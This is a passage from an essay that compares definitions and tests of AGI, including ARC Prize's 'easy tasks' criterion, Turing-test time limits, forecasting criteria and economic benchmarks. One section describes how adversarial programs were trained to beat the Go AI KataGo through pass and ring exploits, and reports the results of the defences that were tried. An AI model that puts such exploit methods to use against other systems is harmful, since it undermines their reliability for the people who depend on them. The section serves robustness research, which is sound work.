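Another reply is to read the definition as a claim about search effort, as Legg does. He conceded to Patel that "you'll never have a complete set" of the things people can do. On this reading, a system counts as AGI once its failures are so hard to find that a serious search turns up none. Observers can check the result of such a search, and a failure discovered years later doesn't change it.

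But failures that are hard to find can still do harm. A system that failed 0.1 per cent of easy tasks would fail a million a day if it handled a billion, even though most testers who tried 120 random tasks would see nothing wrong. Those failures might be trivial, or they might all fall on the same group of users. The effort reading also makes AGI a matter of degree, because a search might find no easy tasks the system fails in a week but find some in a year. That may be sensible, but it means that "AGI has arrived" is incomplete unless we also say how hard people looked.

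### Searches with an end

Several people have proposed tests with a limit. The most familiar is the five-minute Turing test, but Temtsin and colleagues point out that Turing never set a time limit for his game. The five minutes come from his prediction that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. His standard was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as when a man pretends to be a woman. When Temtsin and colleagues also ran the game with a man in that role, interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games, so this standard is much harder for a machine to meet than the prediction suggests.

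Forecasting sites have to write stopping rules, because somebody must eventually decide which forecasters were right. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for the date of the first system to meet a set of criteria, which are listed in full in a copy of the question, under the same title, on the prediction market Manifold. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who try to unmask it, build a detailed model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) sets a stricter conversation test, in which all the judges must be experts in how AI systems fail.

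| Version | Who searches | For how long | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamradt's definition | ARC Prize "or humanity in general" | Not stated | Nobody can come up with a task that humans can do and AI cannot |
| Turing's prediction | An average interrogator | Five minutes | The interrogator is right no more than 70% of the time |
| Legg's second round | A team that can look inside the system | "A month or two" | The team finds no cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't |
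| Metaculus' 2020 question | Judges told to ask questions that favour humans | Two hours | One successful demonstration, plus the other three criteria |
| Metaculus' 2022 question | Experts in AI and its failures | At least two hours | At least half the judges rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants |

The expertise expected of the searchers varies. Turing said in 1952 that the questioners should not be experts on machines, while the 2022 question requires them to be.

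Legg's team and ARC Prize also look for something different from what judges in a Turing test look for. They want tasks that the system fails, while the judges look for any sign that they are talking to a machine, which can include too much ability. Jones and Bergen found that when interrogators judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something that any AI should, they tended to be right. A system could therefore fail a Turing test even if no tasks remained that were easy for humans and hard for AI.

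Time limits matter because they restrict how many tasks people can try. At two minutes per task, judges would get through 60 in two hours. If the AI passed 60 randomly chosen tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 5 per cent. Ten people each trying 50 tasks a day for 40 working days would get through 20,000. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a random set of that size would contain about 20 failures. A team that chose its tasks cleverly would probably find more.

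Legg's limit is loose, however. He told Google DeepMind's podcast that he would give the team "a month or two or whatever", and a moment later said a few months. He didn't give the size of the team or say what should happen if somebody found a failure the week after it disbanded. In the same podcast, he guessed that the argument will fade as AI systems become so capable in so many ways that people simply call them AGI. If he is right, the search will end because people lose interest, which is not evidence that further searching would find nothing.

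The 2020 question has a much firmer ending, but a system can qualify without anyone having searched. According to Manifold, the question can close when a system demonstrates that it meets all the criteria, when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it could, or when a committee of three votes that it has, whichever comes first. That is reasonable for a forecasting contest, which needs a date more than a theory of intelligence. But if AGI were defined this way, the company that built the system could declare the search finished.

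A fixed list of tasks gives the search an even clearer end. An older Metaculus question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four tasks that a typical college-educated person can easily complete, including school mathematics and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. But once developers know the list, they can prepare for every task on it, which was Chollet's original complaint about testing skill.

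*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a test that keeps the surprise but limits the time. A judge designs several days of work for a computer or a skilled professional to do online, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. Several days is long enough to test whether a system builds on what it learned the day before. But the test is narrow, because one judge with one job in mind samples very few of the things people find easy.

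None of these proposals includes a way to measure how good the searchers are, although the ELIZA check suggests one. Developers could give Legg's team a version of the system with, say, 20 deliberately planted weaknesses before the team examines the real one. If the team later found nothing in the real system, that result would be worth taking seriously if it had found 19 of the planted weaknesses, but not if it had found only three. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, because developers can only plant weaknesses they have thought of.

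## The objection that a searcher can always find another failure

A search that finds no failures is more convincing when the searchers are skilled, but skilled searchers are also more likely to find one. A team that could find 19 out of 20 planted weaknesses would probably find a few natural ones too, however good the system was. Part of ARC Prize's claim is that a system isn't AGI if it fails even one task that is easy for humans, so if a determined team can always find such a task, no system will ever qualify.

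This objection assumes that every system fails some easy task, and that a system can do so and still be general. The best evidence that such failures exist comes from experiments with Go programs. The argument that they don't rule out generality rests mostly on the fact that people have many odd failures too.

### Choosing tasks because a system fails them

A random sample of tasks shows how often a system fails, whereas adversarial search, in which testers look for tasks that a particular system fails, shows only that failures exist. Suppose a system can do all but 100 of 100,000 easy tasks. It would average 99.9 per cent on random samples but score zero on a benchmark made up of the 100 failures. People who find all the tasks easy would get full marks on both.

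ARC Prize used a mild version of this method to build the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In the first ARC contest, in 2020, the best entry solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that together the entries solved 49 per cent. Most of the successful programs relied on brute force, and the designers concluded that nearly half the puzzles might not require abstract reasoning. According to the changelog that ARC Prize published with the new benchmark, they removed every puzzle that the 2020 programs had solved and wrote new ones around weaknesses they had seen in reasoning models.

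One of the new puzzles tests the use of symbols. Coloured rectangles with holes act as a key, and each rectangle gives the colour for every shape with the same number of holes. Another puzzle tests attention to context. The solver stacks shapes on the left or right depending on the colour of their outlines.

In May 2025 a version of o3 that had scored 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The winning program from 2020 fell from 17 per cent to 1.6 per cent, which is unsurprising because the designers had removed the puzzles that such programs could solve. The average score of ARC Prize's human panel fell only from 64.2 to 60 per cent. But the new puzzles were also harder for people. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates that they took about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the old ones, so the focus on AI weaknesses probably explains only part of o3's drop.

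This is a sensible way to build a test of what AI systems still can't do. But o3's score doesn't mean that it fails at 97 per cent of the tasks people find easy.

### The Go experiments

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, which could have exposed and fixed any simple weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether any remained by training a second program to beat KataGo.

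The attacking program began with a random neural network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the researchers wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it planned ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's inner workings. It would have learned slowly if it had lost every game, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

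The first successful attack exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker steered KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without lookahead. After the researchers gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its test games.

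The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it learned to induce KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo used no lookahead. It won 95.7 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 steps of lookahead per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the attacker won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo.

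The attacker is weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it, but people can copy its method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied its games and then used the ring trick without help from a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

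KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a retrained KataGo that used a little lookahead. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of its games against the same network using 4,096 steps of lookahead.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was longer training on ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defending copy of KataGo took turns to train. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network KataGo uses. The researchers then trained new attackers against each program.

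| Defended program | Lookahead steps per move | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 steps with a new trick that makes KataGo keep giving away two stones for no reason. Most of the reliable attacks, however, were variations on the ring. People barely notice the differences between these variations and find them all about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs easily learn to recognise the rings and can tell beginners how to defend against them. KataGo still lost to new examples after being trained on many others.

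### What a narrow game can show

These results show that a system with very high average skill can still have easy failures. Such failures should have been least likely in Go, where the rules are clear, a player has a limited number of legal moves, and every opponent is already trying to win. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness before one directed search found both.

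The results are harder to apply to a general system, because KataGo isn't one. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo also can't learn during or between games unless somebody retrains it, so it can keep losing in the same way. A person who lost to the ring trick twice would start looking out for rings, and a system that learned as well as a person would presumably do the same.

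The Go experiments support both sides. They show that a searcher with enough access can find simple failures in an extraordinarily skilled system. But the failure in these experiments looks like what ARC Prize would expect from a system without general intelligence, and nobody has shown that a system that can learn from its defeats would remain beatable.

### Easy tasks that the leading models fail

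Testers don't yet need a trained attacker to find failures in general-purpose models. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 125 puzzles that a player solves in a web browser by clicking and dragging, such as getting a sofa round the corner of a corridor. The puzzles have no time limit and require no expert knowledge. People solved 94.1 per cent of them and took about 33 seconds on each. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 16 models in the November 2026 study, solved 74.1 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3 per cent.

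*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 short questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Each question was included only if three people, working independently, all answered it correctly. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra was given three attempts at each question and got credit if any one of them was right. It solved 65.6 per cent of the questions overall, but only 27.5 per cent of the counting questions.

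Su and colleagues got their very low counting result after removing the questions that current models found too easy. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, used existing benchmarks instead and found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 per cent on counting, compared with 94.0 per cent for people. The two studies used different pictures and scoring rules, so the removal of easy questions may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison illustrates how adversarial search can make a moderate weakness look like a near-total inability.

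*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) reports an even larger gap. It set 85 problems that require looking back and forth across an image, such as following a rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 per cent. Coding agents that could write their own image-processing software did better, but the best of them solved only about half of the problems. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so these scores don't show how well it would do.

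If AGI requires that no tasks easy for humans and hard for AI remain, it had not arrived by November 2026. Two months earlier, ARC Prize had found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, so a system can outdo people at learning unfamiliar games and still have trouble with a task involving a sofa in a corridor.

These failures are too common for the objection to apply to them. If a system fails a quarter of a varied set of easy puzzles, people can find its failures without a determined search. The objection will matter much more if failures become so rare that only a trained attacker can find them.

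### The same rule applied to people

People also fail at things that are easy for machines. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal after you measure them, but a program can find that they are equal by counting pixels.

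In the comparison by Rasheed and colleagues, humans score higher on some tasks and AI scores higher on others. The human scores come from the original benchmarks, which tested different groups of people, so small differences mean little.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is in an image | 77.0% | 98.9% |
| Counting objects | 82.7% | 94.0% |
| Reasoning about 3D scenes | 89.6% | 94.1% |
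| Reading documents and charts | 92.8% | 89.3% |
| Solving maths problems that involve images | 92.5% | 78.7% |

People are weak at some tasks that seem suited to them. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, includes questions that depend on whether objects are within a certain distance. In real scenes, people answered 71.3 per cent of these correctly and GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6 per cent, although the people and the models saw different sets of questions. In simulated scenes where people had to account for movement, they picked the three closest objects correctly only 25 per cent of the time and often answered as if nothing had moved, but they still did better than all the base models.

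If ARC Prize's rule were reversed, people would count as general only if no tasks were easy for AI and hard for people. There are many such tasks, so people would not count as general. Almost nobody would accept this conclusion, and the objector argues that we have no better reason to accept the original rule.

Choosing tasks by who fails them adds to the problem, because it can make equally good solvers look unequal. If two solvers each independently solve a random half of 1,000 puzzles, each will solve about 250 that the other fails. A benchmark made from either set of 250 would give one solver full marks and the other zero. Similarly, a tester who keeps only the tasks that people pass and machines fail will find a gap in favour of people, and one who keeps only the reverse could find a gap in favour of machines.

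A more awkward version of the argument applies the same test to individual people, without reversing anything. ARC Prize judges one AI system at a time, but often judges people as a group. The average person solved 66 per cent of the tasks they tried on ARC-AGI-2. In the study by Ding and colleagues, people solved all three versions of a puzzle only 84.8 per cent of the time. If a single failure on an easy task rules out general intelligence, then no individual has it. A stricter definition of "easy" would reduce the number of human failures, but people get tired and make slips even on tasks that nearly everyone can do.

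### Minds of a different shape

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has called AI systems "alien beings". If that's right, an AI system isn't an unfinished person, and the tasks easy for humans that it fails would show how it differs from us rather than how far it is from being general. The last few differences might never go away, because nobody would have much reason to remove them.

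The failures on visual tasks fit this picture fairly well. Ding and colleagues found that the strongest models failed mostly because they misread the screen. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models take in an image once and work from that, whereas people keep looking back to check. A blind person would also fail every question in HumanSightBench, yet blind people clearly have general intelligence. So some failures on easy tasks are failures of the senses. ARC's grids largely avoid this problem because a model can receive them as numbers, but ARC Prize's claim covers tasks of every kind.

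Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. A little arithmetic shows how that could be true. A black-and-white grid of 3 by 3 cells can have $2^9 = 512$ different patterns. The number of possible rules for sorting those patterns into two piles is

$$2^{512} \approx 10^{154}$$

People quickly learn a rule such as "more black than white", but nearly all of the $10^{154}$ rules follow no pattern anyone could describe. The only way to learn one of those is to memorise the correct pile for each of the 512 grids. A computer could easily do this, though a person would find it miserable. Our intelligence seems general to us partly because we can learn the rules we care about.

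This doesn't make people look especially limited, because no learner could work out a patternless rule from a few examples. LeCun's view is stronger if human minds also tend to miss many rules that do have a pattern. We don't know how many such rules exist, and we would be bad at noticing them.

### Which failures should count

Chollet can accept most of this, because he openly chose human tasks as his reference, knowing how specialised human thinking is. If "general" means "at least as broad as a human", the reversed rule is a different rule. Similarly, we can call someone fluent in French because they can say whatever French people say, even if most French people can't speak Japanese.

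That answers the symmetry argument for anyone who shares his sense of "general", but it doesn't account for individual people who fail easy tasks. ARC Prize could address this by comparing success rates and requiring a system to do about as well as a typical person on every kind of task that people find easy. A system would then fail if it did much worse than people on any of these kinds of task, but not because of a single wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra would still fall short, because it scores 74 per cent on the sofa puzzles and similar ones, well below people's 94 per cent.

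Another reply is that a rare, contrived failure is different from a failure to learn. This seems right, but a company could abuse it by calling any embarrassing failure contrived. A fairer test would be to show the system its mistake, explain it and then try a new variation. People who know about the Müller-Lyer illusion still see one line as longer, but they know to check with a ruler. KataGo's trouble with rings was extremely rare in ordinary play, but it persisted through a great deal of practice, so I would count it as a failure to learn.

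We can also learn about a system from how its gaps close. If developers can remove failures only one at a time, each fix covers the reported case but not similar ones. This is roughly what happened in Go, where Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little effort, but slight variations on the same attack still worked. If a searcher keeps finding failures in such a system, they are evidence about how it learns, even if each one is trivial.

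Fixing one failure can also improve performance on other tasks. Ding and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 worked solutions to new versions of their puzzles. Its score rose from 1.6 to 33.1 per cent. It also improved on seven benchmarks outside its training, gaining 9.9 points on one with questions about videos of real rooms. The model evidently learned something more general than the answers, but it still scored far below people, who needed no worked solutions.

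Researchers could use this evidence to track how much effort each new failure takes to find. The first ring attacker was trained with 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 82 per cent of 50 games even when KataGo used a million lookahead steps per move. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, the final attacker had used 26 per cent as much computing power as the defender and won only 42 per cent of games, against a defender with far less lookahead. So failures became harder to exploit, but not by much. If a system learned as people do, the difficulty should rise much faster, because each lesson would also protect it against attacks nobody had tried yet.

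## The objection that tasks easy for people may not matter

Someone could agree that KataGo's trouble with rings is a failure to learn and still not see why it matters. An accountancy firm wants a system that can do accounts, and nobody has shown that this has much to do with moving a sofa round a corner in a web browser. On this view, ARC Prize is looking at the wrong tasks. A system that does most of the world's work should count as AGI even if it fails a puzzle that children can do, and solving every such puzzle isn't enough if the system is no use for anything else.

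People who think this way have proposed other definitions, based on useful work or on breadth of ability.

### Judging AGI by useful work

The best-known rival definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), new principles from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, are increasingly about the present and not only about a future AGI. But people still quote the charter when they argue about whether AGI has arrived.

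The wording is stricter than ARC Prize's in one way and looser in two. "Outperform" means that the systems must beat people, not just match them. But "most" means that they could be very bad at a great deal of work and still qualify. The plural "systems" would also allow many specialised programs to qualify by doing most of the work together, even if none of them is general.

The charter gives no method of scoring. Somebody would have to list the kinds of work, weight them and compare machines with people at each, and the result could depend on the weights. Suppose office work makes up 60 per cent of wages but 40 per cent of jobs, and AI systems outperform people at all of it and at nothing else. They would then outperform people at most economically valuable work if we count wages, but not if we count jobs.

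### Judging AGI by breadth

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a framework that rates AI systems on performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions. Performance is "the depth of an AI system's capabilities", meaning how it compares with people at a given task, and generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

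*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that the thresholds are percentiles of skilled adults. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. DeepMind's AlphaGo is a Virtuoso, but only at Go. The general systems of about 2024 reached only the "Emerging" level, below Competent.

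To score a system this way, testers would choose a threshold and count the tasks where the system reaches it. A system that beat the median skilled adult at 80 tasks out of 100 and did terribly at the other 20 would presumably count as Competent AGI. By ARC Prize's standard, it would not be AGI if ordinary people found even one of those 20 tasks easy.

The framework does include learning. The table of levels in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which is based on the original, describes "general" as covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. But learning is one item among many there, whereas for Chollet it is what intelligence consists of. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues also judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so they have no objection in principle to skill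 that a developer has produced with large amounts of training data or built-in knowledge.

The main practical difficulty is that someone still has to choose the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of settling claims about AGI, finds that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which argues that existing efforts, including Chollet's, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a new list of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

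*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, had already provided such a list. It defines AGI as "matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and bases its tests on a theory that psychologists use to classify human abilities. The tests cover ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, and both were particularly weak at storing long-term memories.

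An average can hide a serious gap. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) points out that a system with 90 per cent for speed and zero for memory storage still gets nine points for speed, and doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain new information between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises averaging on similar grounds. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would score 90 per cent, which suggests it is close to AGI, even though it couldn't remember anything from the day before.

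These criticisms, however, are about how close a system is to AGI, not when it gets there. The average can reach 100 per cent only if all ten domains do. Hendrycks and colleagues' standard for reaching AGI is therefore almost as strict as ARC Prize's, because a single missing ability rules out AGI. Unlike ARC Prize, they name the abilities in advance, which has the advantages and drawbacks of any fixed list.

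### The argument that AGI is already here

Four academics at the University of California San Diego went much further in a February Comment in *Nature*. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argued that current language models are already AGI. It started from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy site Daily Nous.

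Their argument begins by removing demands that no person meets. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the Comment, lists perfection and mastery of every field among them. General intelligence also doesn't have to work the way a human brain does. Chen and colleagues then consider evidence in three tiers:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
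- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They hold that the leading models have reached expert level, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, without requiring anything like an olympiad medal. They conclude, as Chen told Johnson, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

People who raise this objection think odd failures are compatible with general intelligence. Models make things up, but people have false memories and fall for illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. This comparison excuses isolated wrong answers, but not a whole kind of easy task on which models do far worse than almost everyone. We would suspect something was wrong with a person who failed nearly every unfamiliar game they tried, as the leading models did in the spring of 2026.

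On slow learning, the Comment points out that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery can be as good at chess as one who took a year. Chollet would agree, but he claims that the difference in learning speed shows up when both are given a new game, which the comparison leaves out. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, raised the related difficulty that a large enough lookup table could also give the right answers.

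Chen and colleagues disagree with the economic definition too. Johnson reports that they regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not part of it. They also think that an intelligent system needn't act on its own initiative, whereas OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". A model could therefore count as AGI under their definition but not under OpenAI's.

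*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the Comment, calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI systems may have it in one sense and lack it in another. On that view, people who agree on exactly what a model can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI.

| Definition | Standard | Does one missing ability rule out AGI? | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
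| OpenAI's charter | Beat people at most economically valuable work | No | Count if they are valuable work |
| "Levels of AGI" | Reach a percentile of skilled adults on most tasks | No | Add to generality, but AGI doesn't require them |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Match a well-educated adult in ten domains | Yes, if it is one of the ten | Left out |
| Chen and colleagues | Do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do | No | Not required |
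| ARC Prize | Leave no task that is easy for people and hard for AI | Yes, if people find the task easy | Covered by the wording, absent from the benchmarks |

### Poor at games, good for business

If ARC's tasks had nothing to do with useful work, we would expect some systems to be useful but bad at ARC, and others to be good at ARC but no more useful than before. In 2026 there was an example of each, or something close to it.

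In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, while revenue at the leading AI companies was growing fast. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes the same contrast three months later. GPT-5.6 Sol had set a new record on the ARC-AGI-3 games with only 7.8 per cent, yet OpenAI said that Sol had carried out the final stage of a smaller model's training by itself.

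A company can sell a lot of AI while its models fail at games that people can play. ARC Prize has never denied this. Revenue is also a poor measure of ability. Spreadsheet software earns a lot of money without being intelligent, and revenue depends on prices, marketing and how many customers have heard of the product.

In September, GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3 in one of its two test set-ups. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created, and perhaps on Astra as the AGI model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the model as state-of-the-art at professional work. But the announcement included no score on GDPval, OpenAI's own set of economically valuable tasks, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

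Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs its own version of that benchmark, called GDPval-AA. On 9 September, it reported that Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### What GDPval-AA measures

GDPval-AA has 220 tasks from 44 occupations. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the model acts as a touring band's sound technician. It has to produce a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor, including a monitor at about the ten o'clock position for the drummer, who also sings.

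The model gets the instructions and any reference files, and can search the web, look at images and run code on a virtual computer. It has up to 250 turns, each made up of one message and any tools it uses with that message. It can't ask anyone questions. When it finishes, it submits its files.

An AI model then compares two anonymous submissions for the same task and picks the better one. Artificial Analysis draws this judge from a panel of three and converts the results of many such comparisons into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 45 points higher should win about 56 per cent of the time:

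$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-45/400}} \approx 0.56$$

The judges preferred Sol's work somewhat more often than Astra's, but Astra did not do badly. The 45-point gap is probably not just noise. Leading models' ratings on a later version of the benchmark have margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, and if the margins for Astra and Sol were similar, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

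The meaning of the gap is less clear. Astra took an average of 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra may have been worse at the work, or it may only have stopped sooner. One of the three judges is GPT-5.6 Sol, which might be biased toward documents like its own, although it isn't told which model wrote them.

GDPval-AA also can't show whether a model meets the charter's definition. Its ratings compare models with each other, not with people, so neither a high nor a low rating shows whether a model does better than human sound technicians.

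### Why two cases are not a correlation

The two cases don't show that ARC scores and useful work are unrelated, or that one comes at the expense of the other. They use different measures of usefulness, companies' revenue in one and the quality of a model's documents in the other. People also remember these cases because they are surprising, whereas a model that improved slightly at both games and spreadsheets would attract less attention.

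The September case also depends heavily on which test is used. Artificial Analysis tested Astra and Sol on several other kinds of work at about the same time, and Astra did better on most of them.

| Test | Kind of work | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional tasks in 44 occupations | About 45 Elo points lower |
| AA-Briefcase | Tasks from multi-week office projects | About 90 Elo points higher |
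| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 69% against 60% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long professional documents | 31% against 27% |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | Technical work through a command line | 59% against 40% |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 68% against 72% |

Judging by AA-Briefcase alone, Astra, the model that learned to play the games, also seems to have got better at office work. Its analysis improved there, but its presentation got worse.

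Measuring a correlation requires scores from many models on both tests. With two models, a straight line always fits perfectly. With 20, a correlation weaker than about 0.44 would still be hard to tell from chance. The spring scores would add very little, because nearly every model scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, which leaves almost no variation to compare with the other test.

Another problem is that newer models tend to do better at most things, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will rise together over the years, even if they test quite different abilities. A fairer study would compare models released within a few months of each other, and it would need dozens of these comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, which are about the same age, provide one more. Astra had beaten Opus 5.5 on the sofa puzzles and others like them, but by late November 2026 Opus 5.5 led GDPval-AA and Astra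 wasn't in the top 15.

The cases show that neither kind of success guarantees the other, so a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove that a model will be better at every sort of office work.

### Learning on the job

ARC Prize's defenders can reply that tests such as GDPval-AA leave out learning on the job, which is a large part of what makes an employee useful. A new sound technician gets the stage plan wrong, the drummer points out the mistake, and the technician gets it right at the next venue. After a year, the technician knows which venues have bad wiring. In GDPval-AA, a model can find everything it needs in the instructions, the files or a web search, and it never gets a later job on which to use what it learned.

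Tests of longer jobs don't fully solve this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* has 91 tasks from four multi-week projects, but the model does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier submissions. For later weeks, it may get standard files in place of the work it should already have done. This makes the scoring fairer, because an early mistake doesn't ruin later work, but it also means that a model isn't penalized for forgetting the whole project between tasks.

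If ARC-AGI-3 measures learning, Astra's result on GDPval-AA is weak evidence against it, because GDPval-AA requires so little learning. Better evidence would come from a job that lasts for weeks, where the system has to learn from its mistakes and from the people around it. If models that do well at ARC-AGI-3 were no better than others at learning such a job, that would seriously weaken the defence. ARC Prize can't assume they would be better, since learning a small game in 20 minutes may have little in common with learning a job over the first year.

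ARC Prize can also reply that a measure of current economic value gives credit for skill gained from large amounts of training data. Alberto points out that any construction crane can do economically relevant work. A company could train a model on thousands of good spreadsheets and sell a system that does accounts well but would fail if the accounting rules changed.

An economic definition also depends on prices, which AI can change. If AI systems do bookkeeping almost for free, bookkeeping will soon make up a smaller share of the economy, and the work they can't do will make up a larger share. AI could therefore take over one occupation after another without doing most of the economically valuable work, measured by what people pay for it. Fixing the list of jobs at some date avoids this problem, but then the definition refers to an economy that no longer exists.

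An accountancy firm doesn't care much whether its software learned quickly or trained on a million ledgers. A government worried about unemployment would also be right to consider what work AI can do before how well it solves coloured-grid puzzles. The economic definition suits people who want to know how AI will affect jobs, but it is a bad guide to whether a system could learn a job that nobody has trained it for.

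### Easy tasks that are worth money

The objection also assumes that tasks people find easy are trivial. Many are, but it would be hard to keep a job without being able to remember on Tuesday what your manager told you on Monday. Nobody pays extra for this ability because nearly everyone has it, yet it has been one of the hardest things for AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues called long-term memory storage a critical deficit in 2025, and Reynolds noted that many models scored at or near zero and relied on long prompts or on looking things up in outside files.

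Cooks, cleaners, nurses and builders spend much of the day picking things up and putting them in the right place, and most adults could do much of this without training. A system that could do all of this handling would be worth an enormous amount of money.

The objection that easy tasks don't matter is a much fairer criticism of ARC's benchmarks than of ARC Prize's definition. Solving coloured-grid puzzles has no economic value, but the definition covers all tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, including some that support a large part of the economy. An AI system that could do all of them would almost certainly be useful.

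### Whether physical tasks count

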